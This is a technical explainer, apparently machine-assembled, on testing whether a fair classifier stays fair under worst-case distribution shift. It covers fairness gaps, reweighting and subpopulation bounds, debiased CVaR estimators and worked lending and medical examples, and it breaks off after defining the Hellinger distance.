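# Testing a Fair Classifier Against Worst-Case Distribution Shift Before Deployment

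## What the test asks, and the ideas it rests on

A classifier is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that sorts new cases into classes. A bank's classifier, for example, takes a loan application and returns "approve" or "refuse". Because such decisions affect people, developers and regulators often check that a classifier treats groups alike. They run it on a sample of cases with known outcomes and compare its approval rates or error rates for, say, women and men. The result describes the population the sample came from. But applicants change with the economy, and a bank may use the same classifier in a region where nobody has measured those rates. A test against worst-case distribution shift calculates, before deployment, how large the gap between the groups' rates could become if the population changed by no more than a stated amount.

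A small change in the data can be enough to make a fair classifier unfair. In *Ensuring Fairness Beyond the Training Data*, Mandal, Deng and colleagues (2020) applied an existing method for training fair classifiers to COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants published by the news organisation ProPublica. On the original data, the groups' rates of positive decisions differed by at most 0.02. The researchers then searched for a way to weight the records that would increase this difference, and found weights that raised it to at least 0.2, although each feature on its own looked almost the same as before. Ordinary drift can also make a classifier less fair. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) used US census data to show that a classifier trained to predict incomes in 2014 could be both less fair and less accurate on data from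 2018.

Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022) proposed the test as an open problem in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*. They argued that developers rarely have several independent datasets and cannot try a classifier in every population where it might be used. They suggested "a model-agnostic test", one that works for any classifier, to verify that a classifier is safe to deploy by examining it under the worst-case target distribution, without previous knowledge of the real environment. The proposal is a few sentences long and leaves open which distributions to search, which measure of fairness to use and what counts as a pass. Chen and colleagues had already provided part of an answer by deriving a general upper bound on how unfair a given classifier can become under limited shift. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025) present a recent and fairly complete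 version of the test in *From Fragile to Certified*. They compute the worst-case unfairness over a set of plausible distributions and compare it with a tolerance.

The tester must still assume something about the future, because an unlimited worst case is useless. If the tester allowed any reweighting of the evaluation data, a reweighting could put all of one group's weight on a single approved applicant and all of the other group's weight on a single refused one. The approval rates would then be 1 and 0, the widest possible gap, and only a classifier that gives everyone in the data the same answer would pass. The tester must therefore state a shift set, the collection of target distributions that the test will consider, and the result holds only for that collection.

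### Fairness criteria, and a lending example

$X$ denotes an applicant's features, $A$ group membership, $Y$ the true label (1 if the applicant would repay) and $\hat Y$ the decision (1 for approval). The source distribution is the joint distribution of $X$, $A$ and $Y$ that the evaluation data came from. The target distribution is the joint distribution of the same variables in deployment.

Demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates across groups. For two groups and a distribution $Q$, the fairness gap is

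$$\Delta_{DP}(Q)=\left|\,P_Q(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)-P_Q(\hat Y=1\mid A=2)\,\right|.$$

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of the US "four-fifths rule", which requires every group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The paper defines demographic parity "under a distribution", and the test depends on that qualification because it means a classifier can be fair only on a particular population.

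Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Second, a perfectly accurate classifier violates it when the groups differ in base rate, the share whose true label is positive. Their alternative, equalized odds, requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups (equal true positive rates), and that the same hold for people who would default (equal false positive rates). Equal opportunity keeps only the requirement on true positive rates. Both criteria depend on the recorded label, so if past defaults reflect past discrimination, the measurement will too.

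Equalized odds produces two gaps, and papers combine them differently. Suppose the true positive gap between two groups is 0.10 and the false positive gap is 0.02. Ehyaei and colleagues keep the larger gap, 0.10. Mandal and colleagues average the two, which gives 0.06. Chen and colleagues sum both gaps over every ordered pair of groups, which gives 0.24. With a tolerance of 0.08, the same classifier would pass under the average and fail under the other two formulas. Using the larger gap is the easiest to defend, because a small gap in one rate then can't mask a large gap in the other.

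A lending classifier with two groups will serve to compare the methods. In each group half of the applicants would repay, so the base rate is 0.5. The classifier approves 80% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not. Out of 1,000 applicants in either group it approves 400 good risks and 100 bad ones:

$$0.5\times 0.8+0.5\times 0.2=0.5.$$

Both groups have an acceptance rate of 0.5, a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Every gap is zero on the source, and the classifier is right in 80% of cases. It would pass an ordinary fairness check, so any gap it shows in a worst-case test comes from the shift.

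### How a population can shift

Distributions can change in several ways, and the usual names go by which part moves and which part stays put.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays fixed | In lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of features, and possibly of groups | The chance of repayment given features and group | More applicants have irregular incomes, but such applicants repay as often as before |
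| Label shift | The overall share of positive labels | The features of repayers, and of defaulters, within each group | Defaults rise everywhere, but repayers and defaulters look as they did |
| Shift in group shares (demographic shift) | The proportion of applicants from each group | In the pure case, everything within each group | A new branch draws more applicants from group 2 |
| Base-rate shift within a group | The share of one group that would repay | In the pure case, the features of that group's repayers and defaulters | A factory that mostly employed group 2 closes |
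| Concept shift | The chance of repayment given features and group | Often the mix of features | A recession makes identical applications riskier |

These changes affect the fairness criteria differently. If only the groups' shares of the population change, the gaps between groups stay the same, because each rate is a proportion within one group. A change in one group's base rate changes that group's acceptance rate but can leave its true and false positive rates unchanged. Barrainkua and colleagues judge that most real shifts combine several kinds of change, which is a reason for caution with any test that allows only one kind.

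### From robust training to robust testing

The machinery for searching a set of distributions comes from distributionally robust optimisation. Its usual starting point is a 1958 study by Herbert Scarf of a newsvendor who must decide how many papers to stock while knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, set the approach between two older ones. Stochastic programming assumes one known distribution and minimises the average loss under it. Robust optimisation drops probabilities and guards against the worst single outcome, which can make it overly conservative. The distributionally robust version keeps the average but takes it under the worst distribution in a set $S$. Applied to training, it looks for the classifier $h$ that solves

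$$\min_{h}\ \max_{Q\in S}\ \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(h(X),Y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows with the error. The evaluation form deletes the minimum. It holds $h$ fixed and computes only the inner maximum, which Kuhn and colleagues call "nature's subproblem". A fairness test then puts a fairness gap in place of the loss.

Fairness researchers took up the training form first. Mandal and colleagues trained classifiers to keep both the loss and the fairness gap low under reweightings of the training data. In *Robust Fairness under Covariate Shift*, Rezaei, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a predictor against an imagined opponent that labels the target cases to make the predictor do as badly as possible, within limits set by the source data. Their method needs unlabelled target cases during training, so it suits a bank that already holds applications from the new region. It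 does not answer the survey's question, where the target is unknown.

Researchers began publishing on worst-case evaluation as a separate problem at about the same time. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, took the role of a third-party reviewer who receives a finished model and a fixed test dataset. They observed that earlier work had trained models against the worst case but had paid little attention to estimating it accurately. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, likewise chose evaluation "instead of robust training", and they treat an acceptable worst-case loss as grounds for certifying a model before deployment. The methods in both papers bound average loss, so a tester has to rework them to bound a difference between groups.

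Evaluating a classifier is easier than training one because it requires no search over classifiers. The training procedure of Mandal and colleagues alternates between adjusting the classifier and finding the weights under which it is most unfair. Adjusting the classifier is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method solves every instance efficiently, and the researchers rely on heuristics. Finding the weights is easier. Once the classifier is fixed, its decisions are zeros and ones, and a group's acceptance rate is the weight on its approved members divided by the group's total weight. If the totals are also fixed, the rate is a weighted sum, and finding the worst weights is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve routinely. Since nobody knows the right totals beforehand, the procedure tries a grid of them and keeps the worst result.

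Li and colleagues note that an earlier method for training against the worst subpopulation requires solving a convex program with $n^2$ variables at every gradient step, where $n$ is the number of cases. With 10,000 cases, that is 100 million variables. Their own method evaluates a model that has already been trained, so it can be applied to a large neural network however it was trained.

The worst shift can still be hard to find. Thams, Oberst and Sontag (2022), in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets*, describe shifts by a few adjustable parameters, such as how often doctors order a laboratory test for sick and for healthy patients. Finding the worst parameter values is a non-convex problem, generally NP-hard even with the model fixed, so they solve an approximation. Ehyaei and colleagues point out that off-the-shelf bounds do not apply to fairness gaps,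 because standard robust analyses assume a loss that varies smoothly, while a decision jumps from refusal to approval at a threshold.

### The test in five steps

Put together, these pieces give the following procedure.

1. Fix the classifier and choose the fairness gap. The evaluation data must be labelled cases, with group membership, that played no part in training.
2. Choose the shift set: which parts of the distribution may change, and by how much. At a shift size of zero the set contains only the source, and the test reduces to an ordinary fairness check.
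3. Bound the worst-case gap, the largest gap over the whole set, from above.
4. Allow for sampling error, since the evaluation data are only a sample from the source.
5. Compare the result with the tolerance, the largest gap that the deployer or regulator will accept, and approve the classifier only if the bound lies at or below it.

In symbols, with tolerance $\tau$, the classifier passes if

$$\max_{Q\in S}\ \Delta(Q)\ \le\ \tau$$

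holds with high confidence.

Whether the third step gives a lower or an upper bound on the worst-case gap determines what the test can conclude. A search that finds a distribution with a large gap proves that the worst-case gap is at least that large, which is enough to reject a classifier. A heuristic search that finds only a small gap cannot justify a pass, because the tester cannot easily tell whether the worst-case gap is small or the search missed a larger one. A pass needs a certificate, which is a proven upper bound stated with its assumptions and confidence level.

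Sampling error also matters. Ehyaei and colleagues trained one classifier per dataset, then repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 cases and recomputed its fairness. The values varied widely. In the lending example, with 1,000 evaluation cases split evenly between the groups, the measured difference in acceptance rates has a standard error of about 0.03. A classifier whose true gap is zero will therefore quite often show a gap of 0.04 or 0.05 before any shift has taken place.

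### What the tester needs to know about the model

Some versions of the test can be run without access to the classifier, using a table of each person's group, true label and the classifier's decision. Hardt and colleagues call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of those three quantities, as demographic parity and equalized odds do. To reweight the table, the tester also needs any features that the weights depend on. Thams and colleagues state that they do not need access to the original predictor because recorded losses suffice.

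New York City's Local Law 144 already requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, based on records of this sort. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that auditors must use data from a tool's past use, and may use test data only when there are too few of those records. The rules also bar auditors from inferring an applicant's race or sex, so applicants who did not report it are left out of the analysis. A worst-case fairness test computed from the same records would leave them out too.

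Records contain only what has happened, and no calculation can remove that limit. For example, Subbaswamy and colleagues note that emergency-department data cannot reliably show how a model would perform in intensive care, where there are events that do not occur in an emergency department. To learn what the classifier would do with a new or altered application, the tester must be able to submit one, which is called query access or black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats this access as the minimum for a meaningful audit, partly because it lets an auditor try situations that have not yet arisen. A test that only reweights existing cases can be calculated without query access, but the access would also let the tester confirm that the table came from the classifier awaiting deployment.

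Other versions of the test use gradients, which describe how the classifier's internal score responds to a small change in each feature. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count gradients as part of white-box access, along with a model's weights and internal activations. They argue that white-box access lets auditors find failures that queries miss. But tests that use gradients apply to fewer classifiers. Ehyaei and colleagues, for instance, assume a continuous score whose gradient does not vanish near the decision boundary. Many neural networks have a continuous score, but a decision tree's score moves in jumps, and a tester who sees only approvals and refusals cannot check the assumption. The 2022 proposal intended "model-agnostic" to mean that records or queries are enough to run the test, so a test that needs gradients does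 not qualify.

### Why accuracy needs its own test

A lender could pass any version of this test by approving everybody. Both groups would then have an acceptance rate of 1 in every population, so the worst-case demographic parity gap would be zero for any shift set. Equalized odds would also be satisfied, since the true and false positive rates would be 1 in both groups. Hardt and colleagues note that a constant predictor like this satisfies their criterion trivially, as does any rule that ignores the applicant, such as a coin toss. In the lending example, approving everybody is right only half the time, compared with 80% for the original classifier. In a target population where three in ten applicants would repay, it is right 30% of the time.

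When fairness is the only requirement, a larger shift set favors classifiers that pay less attention to the applicant. If unlimited reweighting is allowed, only constant classifiers, which give everyone the same answer, can pass, and a very large set comes close to that. Mandal and colleagues found a milder form of this effect in their experiments, where classifiers that stayed fair under more reweightings were less accurate. Ehyaei and colleagues prove that non-constant classifiers can meet their criterion, but their proof doesn't establish how accurate those classifiers are. The tester therefore needs to set a minimum accuracy as well as a maximum fairness gap, and check both over the same shift set. Methods that bound worst-case loss can handle the accuracy check without modification.

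## Reweighting the evaluation data to find the worst subpopulation

A tester can build a shift set without any theory of how the population will change, by considering every subpopulation above a chosen size. The tester picks a share $\alpha$, say 0.8, and admits every distribution that could describe at least that share of the source. Formally, $Q$ belongs to the set if the source $P$ is a mixture

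$$P=a\,Q+(1-a)\,Q'\quad\text{for some } a\ge\alpha,$$

where $Q'$ describes the remaining people. At $\alpha=1$ nobody remains, and the set contains only the source. Smaller values of $\alpha$ admit smaller subpopulations, which can differ more from the source.

An equivalent definition is that no case weighs more than $1/\alpha$ times as much under $Q$ as under $P$. The first definition implies this limit because $aQ$ is a part of $P$, so no case's weight can grow by more than a factor of $1/a$, which is at most $1/\alpha$. Conversely, if the limit holds, subtracting $\alpha Q$ from $P$ leaves no negative weights, and the remainder, scaled up to a total of 1, serves as $Q'$. With $\alpha=0.8$ and 1,000 evaluation cases, the most extreme reweightings drop 200 cases and multiply the weight of each remaining case by 1.25. Any 800 cases can be kept, even if they have nothing in common.

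The set therefore also includes distributions of people who were never in the source population. For example, it includes the distribution of applicants in a new town if each kind of applicant is at most 1.25 times as common there as in the source. It excludes any distribution containing a kind of applicant that the source lacks.

### How far the approval rates can move

Suppose the classifier accepts a share $p$ of a group, and the tester reweights that group on its own. The acceptance rate rises most when every approved applicant has the largest allowed weight. Their combined share then grows from $p$ to $p/\alpha$, or to 1 if $p/\alpha$ exceeds 1. The rate falls most when the refused applicants have the largest weight. They then make up $(1-p)/\alpha$ of the group, and the approved make up whatever remains. So for every $Q$ in the set,

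$$\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{1-p}{\alpha}\right)\;\le\;P_Q(\hat Y=1)\;\le\;\min\!\left(1,\;\frac{p}{\alpha}\right),$$

and some reweighting reaches each limit.

In the lending example, take 500 applicants from each group, of whom the classifier approves 250. With $\alpha=0.8$ the tester may drop 100 from each group. Dropping 100 refused applicants from group 1 raises its acceptance rate to 250/400, or 0.625. Dropping 100 approved applicants from group 2 lowers its rate to 150/400, or 0.375. The source gap was zero, and the worst-case demographic parity gap is 0.25. For any $\alpha$ of at least 0.5 the same steps give

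$$\frac{0.5}{\alpha}-\left(1-\frac{0.5}{\alpha}\right)=\frac{1}{\alpha}-1,$$

and at 0.5 or below the gap is 1. Even at $\alpha=0.95$ it is 0.053. With a tolerance of 0.05, this classifier fails against subpopulations that leave out only one applicant in twenty.

The trouble is that almost any other classifier would fail too. If the groups have acceptance rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the classifier approves at least $1-\alpha$ of each group and refuses at least $1-\alpha$, the worst-case gap is

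$$\frac{1+|p_1-p_2|}{\alpha}-1.$$

The formula depends on the classifier only through its acceptance rates, so two classifiers with the same rates get the same result, however differently they use the applicants' features. Passing at $\alpha=0.96$ with a tolerance of 0.05 is equivalent to having an ordinary gap of at most 0.008, so the worst-case test is the ordinary check with a stricter threshold.

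*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) proves a similar result for error rates. When the set of allowed reweightings is defined by a limit on an f-divergence, which measures how uneven the new weights are across the old cases, the classifier with the lower ordinary error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, until the worst case reaches 100%. Bounded weights give the same ordering, because an error rate $e$ becomes $\min(1,e/\alpha)$. The lending classifier's 20% becomes 25% at $\alpha=0.8$ and 100% at $\alpha=0.2$. The paper attributes this ordering to the yes-or-no loss and the excessive freedom of the set. When every case counts as 0 or 1, an unrestricted reweighting can select people by the outcome itself. A new branch or a recession changes the mix of incomes, ages and districts, but it cannot pick out the refused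 from among otherwise similar applicants.

The tester also has to decide whether $\alpha$ limits the weights within each group or only across the whole population. If the only requirement is to keep 80% of the whole population, all 200 dropped applicants can be accepted members of group 2. Group 2's acceptance rate then falls to 50/300 while group 1's stays at 0.5, a gap of 0.33. The gap can be larger when one group is a minority. Suppose group 2 supplies 200 of the 1,000 applicants and the classifier accepts 100 of them. Dropping those 100 reduces the group's acceptance rate to zero, and dropping 100 rejected applicants from group 1 brings the gap to 0.57. A single $\alpha$ for the whole population allows much larger shifts in small groups, so a tester who doesn't intend that should apply the limit within each group.

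For equalized odds, the tester applies the limit separately to the repayers and the defaulters in each group. At $\alpha=0.8$, the true positive rate can shift from 0.8 to anywhere between 0.75 and 1, and the false positive rate from 0.2 to anywhere between 0 and 0.25. The worst-case gap is again 0.25 for both rates.

### Letting only chosen attributes shift

A less pessimistic test restricts what the weights may depend on. In *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) trained models against subpopulations defined by the features alone. They noted that this can still be too conservative when only some features are likely to shift. Li and colleagues let the tester choose core attributes $Z$, such as age and region, and allow only the distribution of $Z$ to change. Among people with the same $Z$, the distribution of everything else stays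 as it was in the source.

Suppose half of the applicants in each group live in a city, where two in three would repay, and half in the countryside, where one in three would. The lending classifier still approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, so it accepts 60% of city applicants and 40% of rural ones. If only the regional mix can shift, then at $\alpha=0.8$ the city's share of a group can rise from 0.5 to 0.625, and the group's acceptance rate rises to

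$$0.625\times0.6+0.375\times0.4=0.525.$$

The lowest possible rate is 0.475. The worst-case gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.05, and the equalized odds gap stays at zero because the true and false positive rates are the same in both regions.

The result doesn't cover changes within a region. If rural incomes fall, the 40% figure no longer holds and neither does the bound. Adding attributes to $Z$ can account for such changes, but it also makes the bound more pessimistic again. A classifier without randomness gives the same decision to everyone with the same features, so if $Z$ contains all the features, the acceptance rate at each value of $Z$ is 0 or 1 and the worst-case gap returns to 0.25. Average loss is less affected, because people with identical features can still have different outcomes.

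### Computing the worst-case loss

Li and colleagues work with a general loss $\ell$, for which they define the conditional risk

$$\mu(Z)=\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid Z],$$

the average loss among people with a given $Z$. To find the worst subpopulation, rank the values of $Z$ by conditional risk and keep the riskiest until they make up a share $\alpha$ of the source. The average over this tail is the worst-case loss. Financial analysts call it the conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, and use it to measure the average loss of a portfolio on its worst days. It also equals

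$$R_\alpha=\min_{\eta}\left\{\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]\right\},$$

where $(x)_+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. This dual formula replaces a search over all distributions with a search over one number, $\eta$. The best $\eta$ is the level of risk at which the tail begins.

If the classifier errs in 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of cases in five districts of equal size, the tail at $\alpha=0.4$ consists of the two worst districts, with an average error of 27.5%. The formula gives the same result with $\eta=0.20$, since those two districts exceed the threshold by 0.05 and 0.10, the average excess over all five is 0.03, and $0.20+0.03/0.4=0.275$. Reweighting individual cases without regard to district would have given 50%.

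The tester can't observe $\mu(Z)$ directly because the evaluation data contain only one loss per person, which may be 0 or 1 even when the average for similar people is 0.2. The tester therefore splits the data in two and uses one part to fit a regression that predicts the loss from $Z$, with any machine-learning method. The tester then puts the predictions $\hat\mu(Z)$ for the other part into the dual formula.

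This plug-in estimate inherits the errors of the regression. Li and colleagues remove most of the damage by adding a correction, a step that statisticians call debiasing:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\tau(Z_i)\,\big(\ell_i-\hat\mu(Z_i)\big),\qquad
\hat\tau(Z_i)=\begin{cases}1/\alpha & \text{if } \hat\mu(Z_i)\ge\hat q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $n$ counts the cases in the second part and $\hat q$ is the estimated start of the tail. The correction compares actual with predicted losses among the cases in the tail. If the regression predicts a 25% error rate there and the classifier errs in 30% of those cases, the correction adds five percentage points. What results is, very nearly, the average actual loss of the people whom the regression placed in the tail. The tester then repeats the procedure with the parts of the data in exchanged roles and averages the results, which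 is known as cross-fitting.

Li and colleagues prove that the error of the corrected estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, as for an ordinary average, even when the regression's error shrinks only like $1/n^{1/3}$. They also derive a confidence interval that is accurate for large samples. Their finite-sample guarantees contain a constant of unspecified size and a term the tester can't measure, which depends on how far the best available regression is from the true $\mu$. So in practice the tester would report the large-sample interval, whose confidence level is approximate.

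A bad regression can also make the worst case look milder than it is, so a classifier can pass when it should fail. If the regression misjudges the risks, it selects the wrong 40% of people, and their average loss can't exceed that of the worst 40%. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022), which studies the people who benefit least from a policy, shows that an estimate of this form remains a one-sided bound even when the fitted function is wrong. For losses, it is a lower bound. Li and colleagues saw signs of this problem when their fitted risks fell short of the most extreme losses.

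### Drug doses and satellite images

Li and colleagues first checked the estimator on simulated data for which the true worst-case loss was known. The labels followed one rule for most cases and the opposite rule for the 5% with the highest values of one feature. At $\alpha=0.3$ the true worst-case loss was 0.647. The estimates converged to this value as the sample size grew from 1,000 to 256,000 cases, with 40 runs at each size.

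They then turned to warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. Earlier research had found that a simple linear model predicts the dose about as well on average as more complicated ones, but left open whether it does worse for some patients. To test this, they used data on 4,788 patients, let $Z$ include every recorded feature, and compared linear regression, ridge regression, boosted trees and random forests over 50 random repetitions. The linear model matched the others down to $\alpha=0.05$, roughly the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over. But all four models did badly at $\alpha=0.05$, with a loss up to six times the average.

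The second application tested whether worst-case loss on old data can identify the model that will perform best on later data. Four models classified satellite images into 62 kinds of land use. Three started from networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The fourth used CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. On images taken up to 2013, the four were about equally accurate, and one of the ImageNet models had the lowest average loss. The CLIP model had the lowest estimated worst-case loss, with $Z$ made up of location, year, cloud cover and similar data, and its lead grew as $\alpha$ fell. Images from 2016 to 2018 then served as the target.

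| Model | Accuracy, to 2013 | Average loss, to 2013 | Accuracy, 2016–18 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–18 | Loss in Africa, 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-based | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 3.08 |
| DenseNet, standard training | 0.61 | 2.78 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 5.41 |
| DenseNet, invariance training | 0.59 | 2.44 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 4.46 |
| DPN-68 | 0.61 | 2.75 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 5.61 |

CLIP did come out ahead, and two further comparisons had the same outcome. In one, a CLIP variant and a network called ResNet-18 had the same average loss on the old images, 2.84, but their worst-case losses at $\alpha=0.1$ were 3.47 and 5.05, respectively. On the later images, their average losses were 2.85 and 3.36.

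The way the researchers measured loss weakens the evidence. They used cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. CLIP's average loss was originally only 1.6, so to make the models comparable, they rescaled its confidence until its average loss matched the highest among the others. Rescaling changes the losses but not the classifications, so part of CLIP's advantage in the tail may reflect how confident it was when wrong. Its lead in accuracy, which rescaling can't affect, was smaller, at three to five percentage points overall and five to seven in Africa. The researchers left a thorough study of the yes-or-no loss to future work, although fairness gaps are calculated from yes-or-no decisions.

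### Holding some variables fixed

Choosing $Z$ doesn't let a tester say that one thing changes while another stays put. A hospital might start ordering more blood tests for the same patients. If the tester makes test orders a core attribute, the worst subpopulation may also contain sicker people, because sicker people have more tests. Subbaswamy and colleagues address this by dividing the variables into fixed variables $F$, mutable variables $M$ and the rest, $V$. The source distribution factors into

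$$P(F)\;P(M\mid F)\;P(V\mid M,F),$$

and only the middle factor may change. To enforce this, the worst subpopulation must keep the same share $\alpha$ of the people at every value of $F$. With no fixed variables, the method covers the same shifts as that of Li and colleagues. The difference showed when the researchers examined a diagnostic model at $\alpha=0.6$. Letting all features shift produced a worst subpopulation with a very different age profile, while letting only test orders shift left the ages as they were.

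Their algorithm, the Worst-Case Sampler, runs as follows.

1. Split the data into folds, and set one fold aside.
2. On the other folds, fit a regression $\hat\mu(M,F)$ that predicts the loss.
3. On the same folds, fit a threshold $\hat\eta(F)$ for each value of the fixed variables, such that a share $\alpha$ of the predicted losses at that value lies above it.
4. In the fold set aside, select the cases whose predicted loss exceeds their threshold. These form the worst subpopulation.
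5. Compute the dual formula with $\hat\eta(F)$ in place of the single $\eta$, and add the correction for the selected cases.
6. Repeat for each fold and average.

When the mutable variables take only a few values, many predicted losses are equal, so no threshold cuts off exactly the right share of the data. The researchers then break the ties by adding a tiny random number to each prediction, which changes the worst-case loss by no more than the largest number added.

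The method was tried on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital, 2.1% of which involved sepsis, with 10,000 patients held out for evaluation. The method let test ordering vary while holding demographics and disease status fixed. Its estimate was checked against a second hospital in the same network, which had a similar population but ordered the relevant test for 23% of patients, compared with 11% at the first. In the first hospital's data, the worst subpopulation reached a 23% ordering rate at $\alpha=0.39$. The model's estimated accuracy on that subpopulation was close to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which fell well inside the estimate's 95% confidence interval.

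Researchers rarely compare a worst-case estimate with a real target, as they did here, but they used only one target and chose $\alpha$ from its ordering rate. High accuracy is also easy to achieve on this task, since a model that never diagnosed sepsis would be right about 98% of the time. The more useful finding was that test orders were less closely related to who had sepsis in the smaller worst-case subpopulations, so the model would do worse in hospitals that test widely than in those that test selectively. A second model, trained to withstand changes in test ordering, was significantly more accurate in the worst tenth of cases.

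In *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024) added a step that describes the worst subpopulation in words, so that a deployer gets more than a list of cases and can see whom the model fails. They evaluated a model that predicts when hospital patients will deteriorate, using 60,998 hospital stays and 91 attributes. The model's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who doesn't, was 0.986 on all the data and 0.919 in the worst 5%. A rule-learning program then searched the worst 10% and returned 13 subgroups. Among these, the model had its lowest AUROC, 0.81, for patients with both anemia and a nonspecific lung disease. The method selects the subpopulation with the highest loss, so a different 5% could have an AUROC below 0.919.

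### The dispute over debiasing

Li and colleagues contend that the Worst-Case Sampler is not properly debiased. Both teams drew on *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (Jeong and Namkoong, 2020), which estimates a treatment's effect in the subpopulation where it works worst. Jeong and Namkoong correct for errors in the regression and in the rule that selects the tail, and they solve for the threshold $\eta$ again on the evaluation fold. The Worst-Case Sampler instead uses a threshold fitted on other data. Li and colleagues argue that errors in this threshold need their own correction, and that the published proof is wrong on this point.

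The disagreement turns on a property called Neyman orthogonality, which means that small errors in the fitted quantities have no first-order effect on the estimate. For the threshold, a short calculation can check it. If $\eta$ moves slightly, the expected value of the estimate changes at the rate

$$1-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,P\big(\mu\ge\eta\big).$$

At the correct threshold $\eta$, exactly a share $\alpha$ of the population lies above $\eta$, so the rate is zero. With fixed variables, the same holds at each value of $F$. Subbaswamy and colleagues include this step in their proof. Kallus also fits the threshold separately, in an estimator of the same form, and proves orthogonality for it.

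The objection therefore seems mistaken on the main point. Li and colleagues are right that the method of Jeong and Namkoong is different, and that the proof cites a theorem about optimised functions where nothing is optimised. But the calculation doesn't need that theorem. The choice between the two estimators matters little to a tester, because the dual formula is a minimum over $\eta$, so a slightly wrong threshold can only raise its value, by an amount that shrinks with the square of the error. Both estimators still depend on a good regression for the loss.

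### From average loss to a fairness gap

In both methods the loss can be any number attached to a case, so it can record a decision instead of an error. To bound the demographic parity gap, the tester runs the calculation within each group. Counting each approval as a loss of 1 gives the group's highest acceptance rate, $U$. Counting each refusal as a loss of 1 gives its highest refusal rate, and subtracting that from 1 gives its lowest acceptance rate, $L$. For every shift that respects the limit within both groups,

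$$\Delta_{DP}(Q)\le\max(U_1-L_2,\;U_2-L_1).$$

In the regional example this is $0.525-0.475=0.05$. For equal opportunity, the tester does the same calculation on repayers only, and for equalized odds, the tester also does it separately on defaulters.

The Worst-Case Sampler can find $U_1-L_2$ in a single run. The tester makes group membership a fixed variable and assigns each approved applicant a loss of $1/P(A=1)$ in group 1 or $-1/P(A=2)$ in group 2, and each refused applicant a loss of 0. The average loss is then group 1's acceptance rate minus group 2's. A second run with the signs swapped finds $U_2-L_1$.

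Sampling error grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. In the lending example, unrestricted reweighting at $\alpha=0.8$ raises the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates from about 0.03 to 0.04. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the bounds hold in both directions adds about two standard errors, which raises the bound on the worst-case gap from 0.25 to about 0.33.

Combining separate worst cases assumes that the groups can move in opposite directions, with group 1 shifting towards the city while group 2 shifts towards the countryside. That can happen, for example if an employer of mostly group 2 workers leaves the city. But if the bank opens a city branch that draws equally on both groups, both acceptance rates rise to 0.525 and the gap stays at zero. The separate calculation still gives 0.05, which is a valid upper bound, but a classifier may fail the test because of a population that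 no shared cause would produce.

For shared shifts, the tester can look for the worst case of the difference itself. At each value of $Z$, subtract group 2's acceptance rate from group 1's, then average this difference over the tail where it is largest. Jeong and Namkoong's estimator can be used for this if group membership replaces the treatment and approval replaces the outcome. Both groups must be present at every value of $Z$. Kallus applied such a calculation to a French experiment on counselling for the unemployed. A publicly run program led to 1.22 percentage points more re-employment than a private one, but Kallus found, with 90% confidence, that a subpopulation of about 56% would on average do worse under the public program.

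This average difference equals the demographic parity gap only if both groups have the same distribution of $Z$ in the target. If group 2 lives mostly in the countryside, a shared shift changes the two groups' regional mixes by different amounts, and each acceptance rate becomes a ratio of weighted sums. The tester can then use the grid of linear programs from Mandal and colleagues. The grid takes more work than the separate bounds, so it makes sense to compute the bounds first and use the grid only if the classifier fails them.

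## Bounding the worst case from error rates and the Hellinger distance

Reweighting the evaluation data requires a record of every case, and the resulting shift set leaves out any kind of applicant that the source lacks. Another approach limits how far the target may be from the source, as measured by the Hellinger distance. Its bounds require only a few summary figures, such as error rates, and they cover targets that contain new kinds of applicants.

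### The Hellinger distance

For two distributions $P$ and $Q$, the distance is

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_z\sqrt{P(z)\,Q(z)}},$$

where the sum runs over all possible cases $z$ and becomes an integral for continuous features. The sum measures how much the distributions overlap. It equals 1 if they are identical and 0 if no case can occur under both, so the distance runs from 0 to 1.

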